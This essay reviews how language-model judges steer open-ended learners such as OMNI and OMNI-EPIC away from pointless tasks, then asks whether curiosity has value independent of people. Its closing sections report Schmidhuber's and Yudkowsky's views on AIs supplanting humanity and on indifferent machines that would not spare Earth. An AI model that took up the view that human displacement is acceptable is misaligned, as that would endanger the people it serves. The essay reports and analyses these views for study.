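The results also depend on how similar the items are. It is easier to tell a deep theorem from a routine step, or a contest problem from 28 + 13, than to choose between two serious theorems in the same paper. In Gangloff's study, the same judge scored 0.76 to 0.81 on Mathlib when it saw only statements, but 0.67 within research papers. These studies can't show how much the subject itself matters, because they also differ in the models they tested, the questions they asked and the people they compared the models with. Mathematics may have an advantage because a theorem's proof contains visible signs of its depth, while a story has no obvious equivalent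 for surprise.

### Items that nobody has seen before

An exploring system mostly needs to judge things that didn't exist when its judge was trained. The best evidence that models can do this comes from 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the models Gangloff used. The judge predicted which results authors would state in their introductions slightly better for these papers than for the older ones (0.702 compared with 0.674), so it wasn't relying on having read the papers. But the results were theorems by human mathematicians, mostly in established fields, and a system that writes its own tasks may produce things much less like its judge's training data.

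Models matched people's ratings less closely on problems that models had written. Mishra and colleagues had three models write contest problems, removed the invalid ones, divided the rest into five batches, and asked 30 new participants to rate problems from two of them. People found many of the problems interesting, but the best model's correlation with their ratings was only 0.336 ($R^2$ of 0.11) and not statistically significant. Models that had matched people well on the human-written problems did no better here than the others. Some drop was likely, because the sample was probably only about two dozen problems and had no obviously dull control, but the fall from 0.78 is large.

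*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports a similar problem with research questions. Model judges consistently rated questions written by models as highly novel, and favored them even more when comparing questions directly, but human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or too close to the paper that had prompted them. The judges often missed this unless the researchers explicitly tested for it, so a more specific prompt might help.

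Gangloff came closest to testing whether a judge can recognise trivial variation. A language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and a theorem prover checked that the variants were true. With trivial rewordings removed, the judge rated the original highest in 45% of cases, compared with 26% for random guessing. The 15 features seemed to do better, at 62%, but nearly all of their advantage came from the text before the theorem in its file, which the theorem's author had written to introduce it. Judging is easier for OMNI's judge in one respect, because it sees the tasks together, while Gangloff's judge rated each statement separately.

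All of these studies used fixed sets of items. Only Bradley and colleagues, in a small experiment with evolved stories, asked people about the top results of a search guided by a model.

New concepts may be the hardest case. When Gangloff repeated the Mathlib test with definitions instead of theorems, the judge scored only 0.549, while the features available at the start scored 0.609. The amount of later work that used a definition was a better guide, at 0.677, but it isn't known when the definition is new. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and then decide whether it is worth keeping.

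## How much of the repair comes from human judgment

A model judge keeps a learner out of degenerate attractors partly by passing on what people have already decided is worth doing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber complain that OMNI chooses tasks by what a person would want to learn, and their complaint can be broadened to the claim that the whole repair comes from human judgment. That claim is too strong, because these systems have several parts and some of the failures disappear before the judge does anything.

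The charge also conflates two things that a language model takes from people. One is knowledge, such as the fact that anyone who can collect wood and collect stone can do both in turn. The other is judgment about what is worth doing, such as the view that making a pickaxe matters more than spinning on the spot. A learner could pick up the knowledge by practising, but practice alone won't teach it what is worth doing, because judging that requires some standard of worth to begin with.

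### Which part removes which failure

In the main Crafter experiment, about 91% of the tasks were impossible, so an agent that sampled tasks uniformly spent most of its practice on impossible ones. An agent that chose tasks by learning progress alone, without a language model, did far better. Measuring the agent's success therefore did most to solve the problem of impossible tasks.

For random noise, the experiments by Hou and colleagues show that a reward for progress can work without any information about what people care about. OMNI's own measure of progress may be less reliable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a task succeeds, so that the learner and a randomly acting program both succeed half the time. OMNI's normalisation turns that success rate into 0, which is where its stretching function $f$ is very steep. If each test consists of ten attempts, luck alone will typically put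 the two running averages about 0.05 apart. When they happen to be 0.05 and 0.01, the measured progress is

$$f(0.05) - f(0.01) \approx 0.32 - 0.08 = 0.24.$$

The progress score for a task that the learner suddenly masters peaks at about 0.47 and then fades, while the coin toss keeps scoring indefinitely. Without normalisation, the same chance variation would score less than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues criticise choosing tasks by the gap between the best and average results because this can favour random outcomes, but their own published formulas seem to have the same flaw. OMNI may therefore need its judge to recognise a coin toss from the task description, though a better progress measure would make this unnecessary.

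OMNI-EPIC has Claude estimate difficulty by reading about the tasks the robot has learned and those it has failed, instead of calculating learning progress. The record of successes and failures comes from training, but drawing conclusions from it takes knowledge of how tasks resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues would like the model to do more of this work. Their example is a robot that handles objects well but has never managed to peel an egg. Its success rate stays at zero, so the task looks too hard from the statistics, but a model might correctly judge that the robot is nearly ready for it.

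Some duplicates can be removed without a language model's judgment. In Crafter, grouping similar descriptions handled numerical repeats as well as asking GPT-3 did. In BabyAI, the researchers decided that the choice of object didn't matter, so they treated "go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" as the same task. There are four types of object in six colours, so the judge would otherwise have had to sort 24 versions of a single "go to" instruction and nearly 8 million versions of a chain of five. A learner could also discover that the choice of object doesn't matter if practice with the blue ball improved its success with the red key, which is the kind of connection that MAGELLAN learns to predict.

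The remaining tasks are learnable but pointless, and the judge is the only part of OMNI with any standard for rejecting them. Human judgment seems most necessary for this failure, but the evidence here is the weakest because OMNI's experiments hardly test it. The repeated and compound tasks in those experiments were redundant, since they asked for more of what the learner could already do or would learn anyway. None resembled the arbitrary codes in the corridor of machines, each of which takes real practice to learn and is of no further use. The results show that a model can recognise redundancy, which mostly requires knowledge.

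Du and colleagues came somewhat closer with ELLM, because many of the goals their novelty-seeking learners pursued were senseless. But their comparison still doesn't separate the effect of knowing what is possible from the effect of knowing what is worthwhile.

### What people supply

The judge's training text is the most obvious human contribution, but people also shape these systems in several other ways.

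| Human input | OMNI | OMNI-EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | GPT-3 or GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and an embedding model |
| Prompt wording | Asks for many different skills | Asks for learnable and interesting tasks, and counts usefulness to humans as interesting |
| Worked examples | Three sets of labelled tasks in Crafter and three in BabyAI, none in the kitchen | Five complete environments in code |
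| Starting tasks | Full task lists in Crafter and BabyAI | A bridge, a staircase and a ball game |
| Simulator | A tool-making game, a set of rooms, and a kitchen with 43 kinds of object | A physics simulator and a robot with six actions |
| Researchers' own list of interesting tasks | 15 tasks in Crafter, single instructions in BabyAI | None |

Some of these inputs look like technical details but contain a judgment of worth. Under the BabyAI prompt, the learner should be ready for skills "someone might ask it to perform", which makes usefulness to people part of the goal. In Crafter, the tasks that Zhang and colleagues called interesting all came from the original game, so a designer had already considered them worth including. The simulated kitchen has a fridge, a toaster and a coffee machine, each with states such as open or switched on, so almost any change a program can check there is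 one that somebody once wanted to make.

The worked examples in OMNI-EPIC may explain some of the moving platforms, buttons and levers that the model added in its long run. The prompt that Faldor and colleagues published for proposing tasks has a place for example environments. In one example, the robot presses a button to make a boat carry it across lava, and in another it touches a lever to open a door. The model may have combined and extended these ideas, but it didn't have to come up with the button, the lever or the moving platform. In a later task, touching a button or lever lowers a 25-metre drawbridge, which combines the examples with the original bridge.

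Faldor and colleagues argue that the starting tasks have little influence, because repeated runs from the same three tasks produced very different environments. Those differences show that chance has a large influence, but all the runs could still share limits set by the starting tasks and examples. Finding those limits would require runs that start from something else, such as musical instruments or piles of sand.

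GPT-4 could judge what was worth learning in the kitchen without worked examples. Leaving them out made the system depend less on the opinions of four researchers and more on what the model had learned from people in general.

### Borrowing without a judge

A learner with no language model can also benefit from human judgment. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers helped their curious agents, and they compare the designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners, who also arrange places so that people find their way through them. An agent can follow a route that a designer has laid out just by seeking surprise.

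Burda and colleagues removed one human hint from their experiments, the signal that a game has ended. Most learning programs receive this signal, and games usually end when the player does badly. In Breakout, an agent that earns 1 point for every moment it stays alive can reach a high score without any curiosity. With the signal hidden, dying only moved the agent to another state. Other human choices remained, including the layout of the levels and the score the researchers used to measure success. They warn that the score is only a proxy for exploration, because a game's rewards could be arbitrary.

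Human players bring prior knowledge to these games. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much it helps. They built a simple platform game and made versions in which players could no longer recognise things such as ladders, keys and enemies, though the underlying game stayed the same. Removing some of these cues raised the time people needed to finish the game from about 2 minutes to over 20. The most important knowledge was quite general, such as expecting that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

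In one comparison, people took about twice as long to finish a video game when its ladders were redrawn so that they no longer looked like ladders, while a reinforcement learner performed about the same on both versions. The learner had no prior knowledge of what ladders are for, so changing their appearance made little difference to its performance.

A game's designer can help a player in two ways. One is to use familiar objects, such as a picture of a key, which helps only players who know what keys do. The other is to lay out a level so that it leads the player from one new thing to the next, which can help even a program that knows nothing. Dubey and colleagues measured the first kind of help, so their results don't show how much of curiosity's success in Atari games came from the second. To find out, one could keep each game's rules but shuffle its rooms or obstacles, then check whether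 curiosity still beats random play as often.

A model judge benefits from human judgment in both ways, because it reads descriptions such as "make stone pickaxe" and works in a world designed so that a stone pickaxe makes further tasks possible. If curiosity methods have succeeded partly because of good level design, then replacing the judge with a measure of progress removes only some of the human judgment.

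### Evolving a measure of interest

The closest thing to a counterexample comes from *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), in which Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues search for a program that scores how interesting a mathematical object is. In their environment, FERMAT, a system starts with a few basic concepts and applies symbolic actions to define new ones, form conjectures and try to prove them. The number of possible definitions soon becomes enormous, so the system uses the scores to choose which objects to build on.

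The system evolves the score instead of using one written by hand. A language model proposes scoring programs, the system tries each one in FERMAT, and the model writes new programs based on the more successful ones. Another step picks out useful pieces of code and stores them as functions that later programs can reuse. The evolved programs did notably better than hand-written measures in elementary number theory and in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

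Once a program has evolved, no person or language model has to judge whether each new concept is interesting. People can also read the program to see what it rewards, which is much harder with a judge such as GPT-4.

Human judgment enters through the test of success. The search favours programs that lead the system to rediscover concepts that mathematicians already use. If $H$ is a list of such concepts and $D_I$ is the set that the system discovers when it follows the scoring program $I$, the aim is, in outline, to maximise

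$$F(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|D_I \cap H|\,\right],$$

the average number of discoveries that are on the list. Suppose one program leads to 20 concepts on the list and nothing else of value. Another leads to 15 on the list and 10 new ones that mathematicians would come to prize. The first program wins by 20 to 15, because a concept that nobody has thought of yet counts for nothing.

Rediscovery is still a sensible place to start. Mathematicians agree that divisibility matters, while the new concept a program rates highest might take years to assess. The system may also be able to learn from the list and later do without it, if the evolved program has captured something general. A good test would be to evolve the program on one branch of mathematics, freeze it, and then count discoveries in a branch not used in the search. Gangloff's shared weights transferred between theorem libraries, which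 is some reason for optimism, though human choices shaped both libraries too.

Both approaches depend on human judgment and differ mainly in when they use it. OMNI uses a model of human judgment every time it sorts tasks. Tsoukalas and colleagues use human judgment to select the program that will do the sorting, and the language model that writes the candidate programs has also learned from human mathematics.

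### What borrowed taste may reject

People are poor at recognising the value of things that have no use yet, and a language model trained on their writing may have the same weakness. In Picbreeder, the image of an alien face that later evolved into a picture of a car survived because someone found it interesting in itself. But some stepping stones may bore everyone who sees them, so a search that relies on human taste could lose them.

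OMNI can reverse a wrong label later, but OMNI-EPIC discards a task as soon as GPT-4o labels it uninteresting, so the robot never trains on it and the system gets no evidence of whether the judge was wrong. The generator might propose something similar again. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the generator could also get stuck alternating between kinds of task that the judge keeps rejecting, though they think this is unlikely.

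Setting aside a small share of practice for rejected tasks would take little practice away from the interesting ones. In the earlier example with 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, reserving 5% of practice for the boring ones would raise each one's chance of being drawn from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 1,800. This would be harder in OMNI-EPIC, where training on each task is slow, but even one rejected task in twenty would provide some evidence about the judge's mistakes.

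Faldor and colleagues hope that the archive will help the system go beyond what people have already thought of. They suggest that over longer runs, the generator and the judge could generalise well outside human data, because each decision would depend on this growing record of discoveries. They can't rule out that OMNI-EPIC reproduces environments from its models' training data, but they searched online and found no matches. They add that familiar environments would still be useful.

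An archive can plausibly take a system a long way by small steps, each of which looks reasonable given the last, and after a few thousand tasks the judge may be comparing things that no person has described. But failing to find an environment online is weak evidence that it goes beyond human ideas. A bridge with moving segments, gaps and rainbow colours may be a new combination, but every part of it is familiar.

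A more serious difficulty is that the archive changes what the judge compares a task with but not the criteria it uses, so GPT-4o will judge task 10,000 by the same criteria as task 10. The archive does include a record of what the robot could learn, which no person wrote, but that record doesn't show which tasks were worth learning.

Because OMNI-EPIC's controllers build on earlier ones, the system could also record how much each task helped with later ones. A task that GPT-4o rated dull but that gave ten later controllers a good start would then count as valuable. If the judge were given these results and changed its ratings, evidence from the archive would be correcting human taste, which is closer to what Faldor and colleagues hope for. The robot succeeded more often with inherited controllers, which suggests that earlier tasks do help with later ones, though how much is uncertain.

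Safety is also a reason to keep some human judgment. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended systems have safety problems of their own and ask whether people can control the systems' creativity productively and predictably. People value a creative search because it finds things they didn't foresee, but they can't write a rule in advance against every unforeseen harm. Tight restrictions reduce the danger but may also exclude the best discoveries.

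Clune and Lehman later worked on OMNI, which can be seen as one answer to this problem. Its judge has human tastes, so it guides the search towards things that people recognise but doesn't restrict it. The OMNI-EPIC prompt also requires designs to be harmless to humans and to fit human values. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the judge with feedback from people or other AI systems, partly to make it less likely to choose dangerous tasks.

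Interest and safety are different judgments, however, since a fascinating task can be dangerous and a dull one harmless. If a single judge handles both, relaxing its standard for interest to let in strange stepping stones may also relax its standard for safety. With separate checks, a designer could screen tasks for safety without also requiring that people find them interesting.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

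The existing results fit several explanations of why a judge helps. It may recognise repeated wording, know how the world usually works, or have absorbed human views about what is worth doing. An experiment in Crafter could tell these apart by replacing "wood" with "blick" everywhere. This would affect only the judge, because OMNI's learner receives each task as a set of words that mean nothing to it at first. Dubey and colleagues ran a similar test on human players by disguising the familiar objects in a video game.

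The researchers would also vary the game's rules. One version would keep the usual recipes, and the other would rearrange them, so a player might need water to make a pickaxe and a sword to collect wood. Combining the two changes gives four worlds, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of results across them.

| If the judge mainly relies on | Usual names, usual rules | Usual names, new rules | Made-up names, either set of rules |
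|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated wording | Helps | Helps equally | Helps equally |
| Knowledge of how things usually work | Helps most | Helps less, or does harm | Helps only with obvious repeats |

The prompt's worked examples would also have to use the made-up names or be removed. Numbers and the word "and" would stay, so the judge could still identify collecting three blicks as a variant of collecting one.

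To isolate judgments of worth, the task list would need two more groups. The first would be arbitrary codes that take practice to learn and help with nothing else. Half would have dull descriptions, such as memorising the serial number of a crate, and half attractive ones, such as deciphering an inscription. If the judge accepted the inscriptions and rejected the serial numbers, it would be following human taste and wasting the learner's practice. The second group would be tasks that sound pointless but are necessary for later ones, such as walking round a particular tree twice. These would show how much relying on human taste holds the learner back.

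Each world would need at least five ways of choosing tasks. Learning progress would run alone, then with one of four filters: the model judge, a similarity measure, a random filter that rejects as many tasks as the judge does, and a measure of how much practice on one task helps with others. If $s_b$ is the learner's success rate on task $b$ and $B$ is a set of test tasks that doesn't include $a$, the last filter would use

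$$V(a) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\left[s_b(\text{after practising } a) - s_b(\text{before})\right].$$

An arbitrary code gets a value of about zero, however it is described, and a necessary stepping stone gets a positive one. These values depend heavily on the choice of $B$. If it contained nine versions of collecting wood, collecting wood would look extremely valuable. Drawing the test tasks at random from the world's rules would keep the researchers' tastes from influencing individual choices, but the researchers would still have to decide how to draw the tasks.

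The final score should come from a separate set of tasks, drawn in the same way, that none of the methods had used in training. No person or model would rate these tasks for interest. A second score could count the original Crafter tasks, to show whether a method that does well on the first score also produces what people wanted.

The experiment would take a moderate amount of computing time. Zhang and colleagues needed about 33 hours on one graphics processor for each Crafter run of 100 million steps. A run of 30 million steps, which was enough to show differences in their smaller experiments, would take about 10 hours. Ten runs of each of five methods in four worlds would take about 2,000 hours, plus time for the extra practice needed to estimate $V$.

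Researchers could also ask a group of people to sort the same tasks twice, first from the descriptions alone and then after seeing which ones had helped the learner. If people at first rejected helpful tasks that sounded dull but accepted them after seeing the results, human feedback could correct the judge, as long as the people giving it had seen those results. If they still rejected them, more feedback would only strengthen the mistake, and the correction would have to come from the learner's own record.

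## What the repair implies for valuing curiosity for its own sake

Some people think that curiosity, or the growth of knowledge, is good in itself, whoever has it. They might infer that a universe full of curious machines would be as good as one with people in it. The failures of novelty seeking seem to count against that inference, because the best-known repair relies partly on human taste. Whether they really do depends on what the view claims, and on whether human taste makes things interesting or only helps people find what is interesting.

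### Schmidhuber's theory and his hopes for the future

Schmidhuber has both a formal theory of curiosity and strong opinions about the distant future, so it is easy to assume that the theory supports the opinions. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, presents the theory as an explanation of behaviour, in which the drive to find patterns that improve prediction or compression accounts for science, art, music and humour. *Driven by Compression Progress* defines interest as

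$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}.$$

Here $B$ is the subjective beauty of data $D$, meaning how simply an observer $O$ can describe the data at time $t$, and $I$ is the data's interestingness. A beautiful thing is interesting only while the observer is still finding simpler ways to describe it. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most listeners can't easily hear its structure, and that listeners who have studied its rules tend to enjoy it more.

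This definition doesn't imply that compression progress is good. In the same paper, Schmidhuber gives a practical reason for building curiosity into machines. He thinks that a sufficiently general learning program would discover curiosity wherever it helped, but that building it in saves a great deal of computation. He assumes that explaining the past better helps with future tasks, and he acknowledges that he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity does harm. Someone could accept all this and still think that curiosity is valuable only for what it helps to achieve.

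Schmidhuber's claims about value come from essays and interviews. In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American's blog network (2017), he predicts that AIs with goals of their own will spread through the galaxy and that humans won't play a significant role. He says this is "OK", because human civilisation is one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. In *Die Menschheit ist bloss Steigbügelhalter für etwas Grösseres*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, he says that human dominance of history will probably end, that this isn't bad, and that one can see beauty in humanity helping something greater into the saddle. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he hopes that AI will soon give people longer and healthier lives, and that over billions of years it will make the whole cosmos intelligent.

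In these passages he praises complexity and intelligence, which differ from curiosity. He doesn't say that a universe without people would be just as good, and he told SRF that nobody wants to replace us. So he doesn't go as far as saying that curiosity is good whoever has it and that people are therefore dispensable, though a reader could easily reach that view by combining his theory with his hopes.

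To serve as an account of value, the theory would also need a rule for adding up interest across observers. Suppose value is the total number of bits saved, and a learner discovers a law that shortens its record by a million bits. If a thousand untrained copies of the learner each make the same discovery, the total is a billion bits, although only the first discovery adds to what is known. Someone who values the growth of knowledge would count the law once, while someone who values curiosity might count every copy's discovery, much as people are glad for each child who works out how numbers behave.

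### The argument against a value independent of people

The case against the view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If curiosity is good whoever has it, there must be a measure of what is worth being curious about that does not refer to people.
2. The known measures of this kind all give their highest scores to some worthless activity.
3. The repair for this problem draws on human judgment.
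4. Therefore the value of curiosity, once repaired, is not independent of people.

The first premise is too strong. Most people who think pain is bad in any animal can define it only by starting from their own, yet they don't conclude that a dog's pain matters only because of people. A value could likewise exist without anyone having a measure of it. But an engineer who wants a machine to pursue the value needs some way to recognise it, and so does anyone who claims that a future without people would be as good as one with them. Without a measure, that claim is unsupported, though it might still be true. Whether a value can exist without a measure is a question for a theory of value, and experiments with learning machines won't answer it.

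A measure of interestingness can depend on a mind without referring to people specifically. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe interestingness as a relation between an object's structure and the current state of whoever is learning from it. A defender of curiosity can describe curiosity's value as the same kind of relation, so it is no objection to their view that interest varies with the observer.

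The second premise generalises from the measures that researchers have tried. Surprise rewards the random screen, learning progress rewards the corridor of coded machines, and compression progress rewards the box that encrypts zeros and reveals the key. None of this proves that every measure must fail, and human interest may turn out to be simpler than it looks. Telecom Paris hosts a site on Simplicity Theory, which ties interest to unexpectedness $U$, a difference between two complexities. The probability that an event seems to have had, once it has happened, is

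$$p = 2^{-U}.$$

For example, any particular draw of six lottery numbers out of 49 takes about 24 bits to produce. If "one to six" takes 5 bits to describe, then $U$ is 19 and the draw feels like a one-in-500,000 event. A typical draw takes about 24 bits to describe, so $U$ is near zero and the draw feels ordinary. The random screen scores zero for the same reason. A learner could presumably still spend its time on meaningless coincidences, such as car number plates that match the date. But if a formula of this kind predicted human interest well, it could replace the model judge, and it would not have to refer to people.

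Even then, the formula might describe only a human preference. A chemist can say which molecules taste sweet without referring to people, but that doesn't make sweetness good for a creature that can't taste it. Unlike whether a formula can predict human interest, whether the thing it describes is good for every mind is not a factual question.

### Who decides what is worthless

The word "worthless" in the second premise is a human judgment. A defender of valuing curiosity for its own sake could say that a mind absorbed in the corridor of coded machines is living well, and that people object only because they are parochial.

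Yudkowsky discusses a similar case in *Complex Novelty* (2008). In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer lives as software and changes his own interests from time to time. He has written operas and proved theorems, and is now happily carving table legs, with 162,329 finished. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the latest leg teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the earlier ones. A reward for learning progress would also be zero for that leg, so it handles this case without help from human taste.

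He then asks whether a mind could ever run out of new lessons. He suggests that the busy beaver function, applied to simple computers with a given number of internal states, could supply them endlessly. Its values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For six states he quotes a lower bound with 2,880 digits. No single method finds all the values, which suggests to him an infinite series of insights that don't reduce to earlier ones.

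Each of those lessons would be real, new and hard to anticipate, so this life is better than the one in the corridor. Yudkowsky still grants that someone might not find it exciting, and says that novelty is only one dimension of fun. One reader replied that the next irrelevant mathematical problem is no better than the next table leg. Many mathematicians would presumably disagree. The premise that the optima are worthless therefore holds for random noise, which teaches nothing, but whether it holds for endless real learning depends on one's theory of value.

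### Evidence of interest and what makes things interesting

The argument's main weakness is that "depends on people" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. The premise about the repair is that engineers need human judgments to find interesting things. It doesn't follow that human judgments are part of what makes those things interesting, which is the conclusion.

A judgment can be evidence that something has a property without giving it that property. People judged heat by touch long before they had thermometers, but a stove would be hot even if nobody could feel it. Judgments about politeness are evidence of what is polite and also make it so, because a gesture would be polite if everyone came to regard it as polite.

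One way to see which case interest resembles is to imagine a drug that makes everyone find random static fascinating. If spending a life on static would still be a waste, then what people find interesting at the time doesn't settle what is worthwhile. This doesn't prove that the value is independent of people, because someone could say that what people find interesting now, before taking the drug, permanently sets the standard. On that view, the drug would change people's opinions but not the standard, which would still come from people.

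Yudkowsky leans towards a view of this kind in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that changing human values for the better requires a criterion of improvement that only human brains contain. But where a criterion is stored doesn't determine what it is about. If the only proof of a theorem about prime numbers were stored in human brains, the theorem would still be true after the last brain was gone. Someone who thinks that interest is like a mathematical fact can therefore accept Yudkowsky's claim about brains. His argument is stronger as a practical one, because a standard that no mind contains can't guide anything, even if it is correct.

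The experiments with OMNI and with mathematicians don't show which of these views is right. In OMNI's synonym test, the human-like answer was wrong, which suggests that human judgment is fallible evidence. But it was wrong only about what would help this learner, and helping a learner is useful only if what it learns is worth learning. Likewise, the features that predict which theorems mathematicians single out may be signs of real importance or only of what human mathematicians happen to like.

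Defenders of the view can answer the numbered argument by distinguishing evidence from ground, but this distinction doesn't support the view. If human judgments are only evidence of something else, defenders still have to say what that is.

### Whether different minds would agree

If other minds independently developed the same taste as humans, that would be one reason to treat human taste as evidence. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think that general intelligences, human or artificial, might come to share an idea of what is interesting. They don't count on it, and they warn against assuming that current language models already have such a universal idea.

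Whether different minds converge on what is interesting is a factual question. Agreement among mathematicians is weak evidence that they do, since mathematicians belong to one species and learn much the same mathematics. A better test would be to train learners in separate simulated worlds, with different rules and no human text, and then show them all the same unfamiliar objects. If they chose the same objects more often than their shared design could explain, human taste would look less peculiar to humans.

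If different minds converged on what is interesting, a future without people would be more likely to contain things we would recognise as interesting. Convergence wouldn't make those things good in themselves, because minds can also converge on things that are only useful as a means. Almost any capable system has a use for energy, for example, but that doesn't show that energy is good in itself.

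People have had similar hopes for other values. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, interviewed by Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, says that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out nasty, but that he hasn't quite managed to convince himself of this.

### A bad search rule and a bad goal

Another reply is that a learning rule is only a way of searching, so its failures don't refute the value it was meant to serve. A curious machine may waste time on a screen of random noise, but that doesn't show that knowledge is worthless, any more than eating too much sugar out of hunger shows that nourishment is.

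This works well for prediction error. The goal of learning is untouched, and a better rule pursues it more successfully.

It works less well for compression progress. Schmidhuber says that his framework specifies the objectives of a curious system and leaves open how to achieve them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do treat interest as a heuristic, but one that forecasts compression progress. In the encrypted stream, a learner that expects another large saving gets one, so its forecast is right and the fault must lie in the goal.

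A defender can retreat to the claim that understanding is what matters and compression progress is only a rough sign of it. This is reasonable, and the encrypted stream doesn't refute it. But the defender then has to explain what understanding is without relying on bits saved or on what people would recognise as understanding. Until someone does, it is hard to assess the claim that machines with no human influence would have plenty of understanding. The choice of target is also a question for a theory of value, separate from the factual question of how well a rule finds that target.

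### The argument from boredom

Yudkowsky also doubts that other minds would keep looking for new things. In *Value is Fragile* he imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, and suggests that it would replay one highly optimised experience forever. His companion essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) explains why he thinks boredom is special to creatures like us. People evolved a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but they now want novelty for its own sake. A mind with some other goal would explore only as long as exploring helped it reach that goal, then repeat the best method it had found.

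A simple model supports him. Suppose a mind has $T$ turns, and each option has a fixed value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mind tries $k$ options, then repeats the best of them. Its expected total is

$$\frac{k}{2} + (T-k)\,\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is largest when $k+1$ is about $\sqrt{2(T+1)}$. With 1,000 turns the mind should try 44 options, which takes 4.4% of its time. With a million turns it should try about 1,413, which takes 0.14%. The longer the future, the larger the share of it that goes to repetition.

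Critics reply that getting stuck in a rut is a common way to fail at almost any goal, so capable minds will explore whether or not they value novelty. In the model, exploration lasts if much better options always remain to be found, but dwindles if the mind soon gets close to the best possible. For example, suppose the chance that an option is worth more than $v$ is $1/v^2$ for every $v$ above 1. The value of the best of $k$ options then grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$, and over a long future the mind should spend about a third of its turns exploring, however many turns it has.

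Which case is more realistic depends on the goal and the surroundings. Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Physics limits how efficiently anything can make paperclips, so he expects the machine to think less and manufacture more as the returns from research diminish. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, one reader objects that a machine capable of fusion and of dismantling planets would hardly be dull. Another argues that a system could pursue a single aim endlessly only if it gained an overwhelming advantage over all the others. Rivals would keep changing the problem, and Schmidhuber expects a great variety of competing AIs. One contributor to the same discussion rates the likelihood of a human kind of boredom as "medium" in aliens that evolved and "low" in a paperclip maximiser, but gives little argument.

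Yudkowsky's prediction is about minds that maximise expected utility, which choose whatever gives the best average result by their own standard. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out an argument that advanced AI systems would behave as if they did this. But maximising doesn't itself lead to repetition. A machine whose standard was compression progress would also be a maximiser, and it would get nothing from replaying an experience it had fully learned. The boredom argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that curiosity will appear in every intelligent machine, but it does little to undermine a plan to build curiosity in.

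For machines with built-in curiosity, the greater danger is trivial variation. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make a video game level new. Aliens who counted it as new might never get bored, although to us they would be doing the same thing forever. Yudkowsky also thinks that people rightly don't tire of breathing, or of thinking in general, and seek novelty at a level between the two. Wanting novelty doesn't determine which differences count as new or at what level to seek them. Those are further choices, like the choice of distance measure in novelty search.

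People differ in what they find boring. One commenter on that essay objected that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and another that some people enjoy playing Mario Kart thousands of times. If boredom varies this much, a machine that learns "the human standard" will learn either a compromise between people's tastes or the taste of whoever trained it.

### Taste without concern for people

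Even if the numbered argument is sound and curiosity has value only by human standards, it doesn't follow that the future needs people, because a machine could apply those standards after the last person had died. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings nothing like us, provided its values descend from ours. The conclusion that humanity's disappearance would be a loss needs a further premise, such as that people's lives matter for their own sake. That premise has nothing to do with how learning machines choose their tasks.

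Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as separate qualities, and thinks that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's value. Without consciousness, a machine might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber argues that an efficient compressor will form an internal symbol for the agent itself, because the agent is involved in everything it observes and does. One could call the agent conscious whenever that symbol is active. If he is right, good curious machines would automatically be conscious. Otherwise, whether their discoveries have any value depends on whether knowledge is good when no one experiences it.

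Good taste includes neither sympathy nor consciousness, so inheriting human taste gives a system like OMNI no reason to care whether people survive. A fascination with people wouldn't be enough either. Schmidhuber expects some AIs to be fascinated by life, at least until they fully understand it. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compares this to the way anyone loses interest in things they have understood. His formula implies the same, since interest falls to zero once the observer's description stops improving. A machine that followed his advice to store everything could also keep studying its records of people after they were gone.

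Schmidhuber doesn't find this indifference alarming. In an interview with BCG, a consulting firm, he said that future AIs will be interested mainly in each other, and that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter. But people do destroy ants' nests when they want the land. Whether indifferent machines would be safe depends on what they need and where they can get it. Schmidhuber points out that most of the matter and energy available to them is in space. That would give them a reason to leave the Earth eventually, but not to spare it in the meantime.
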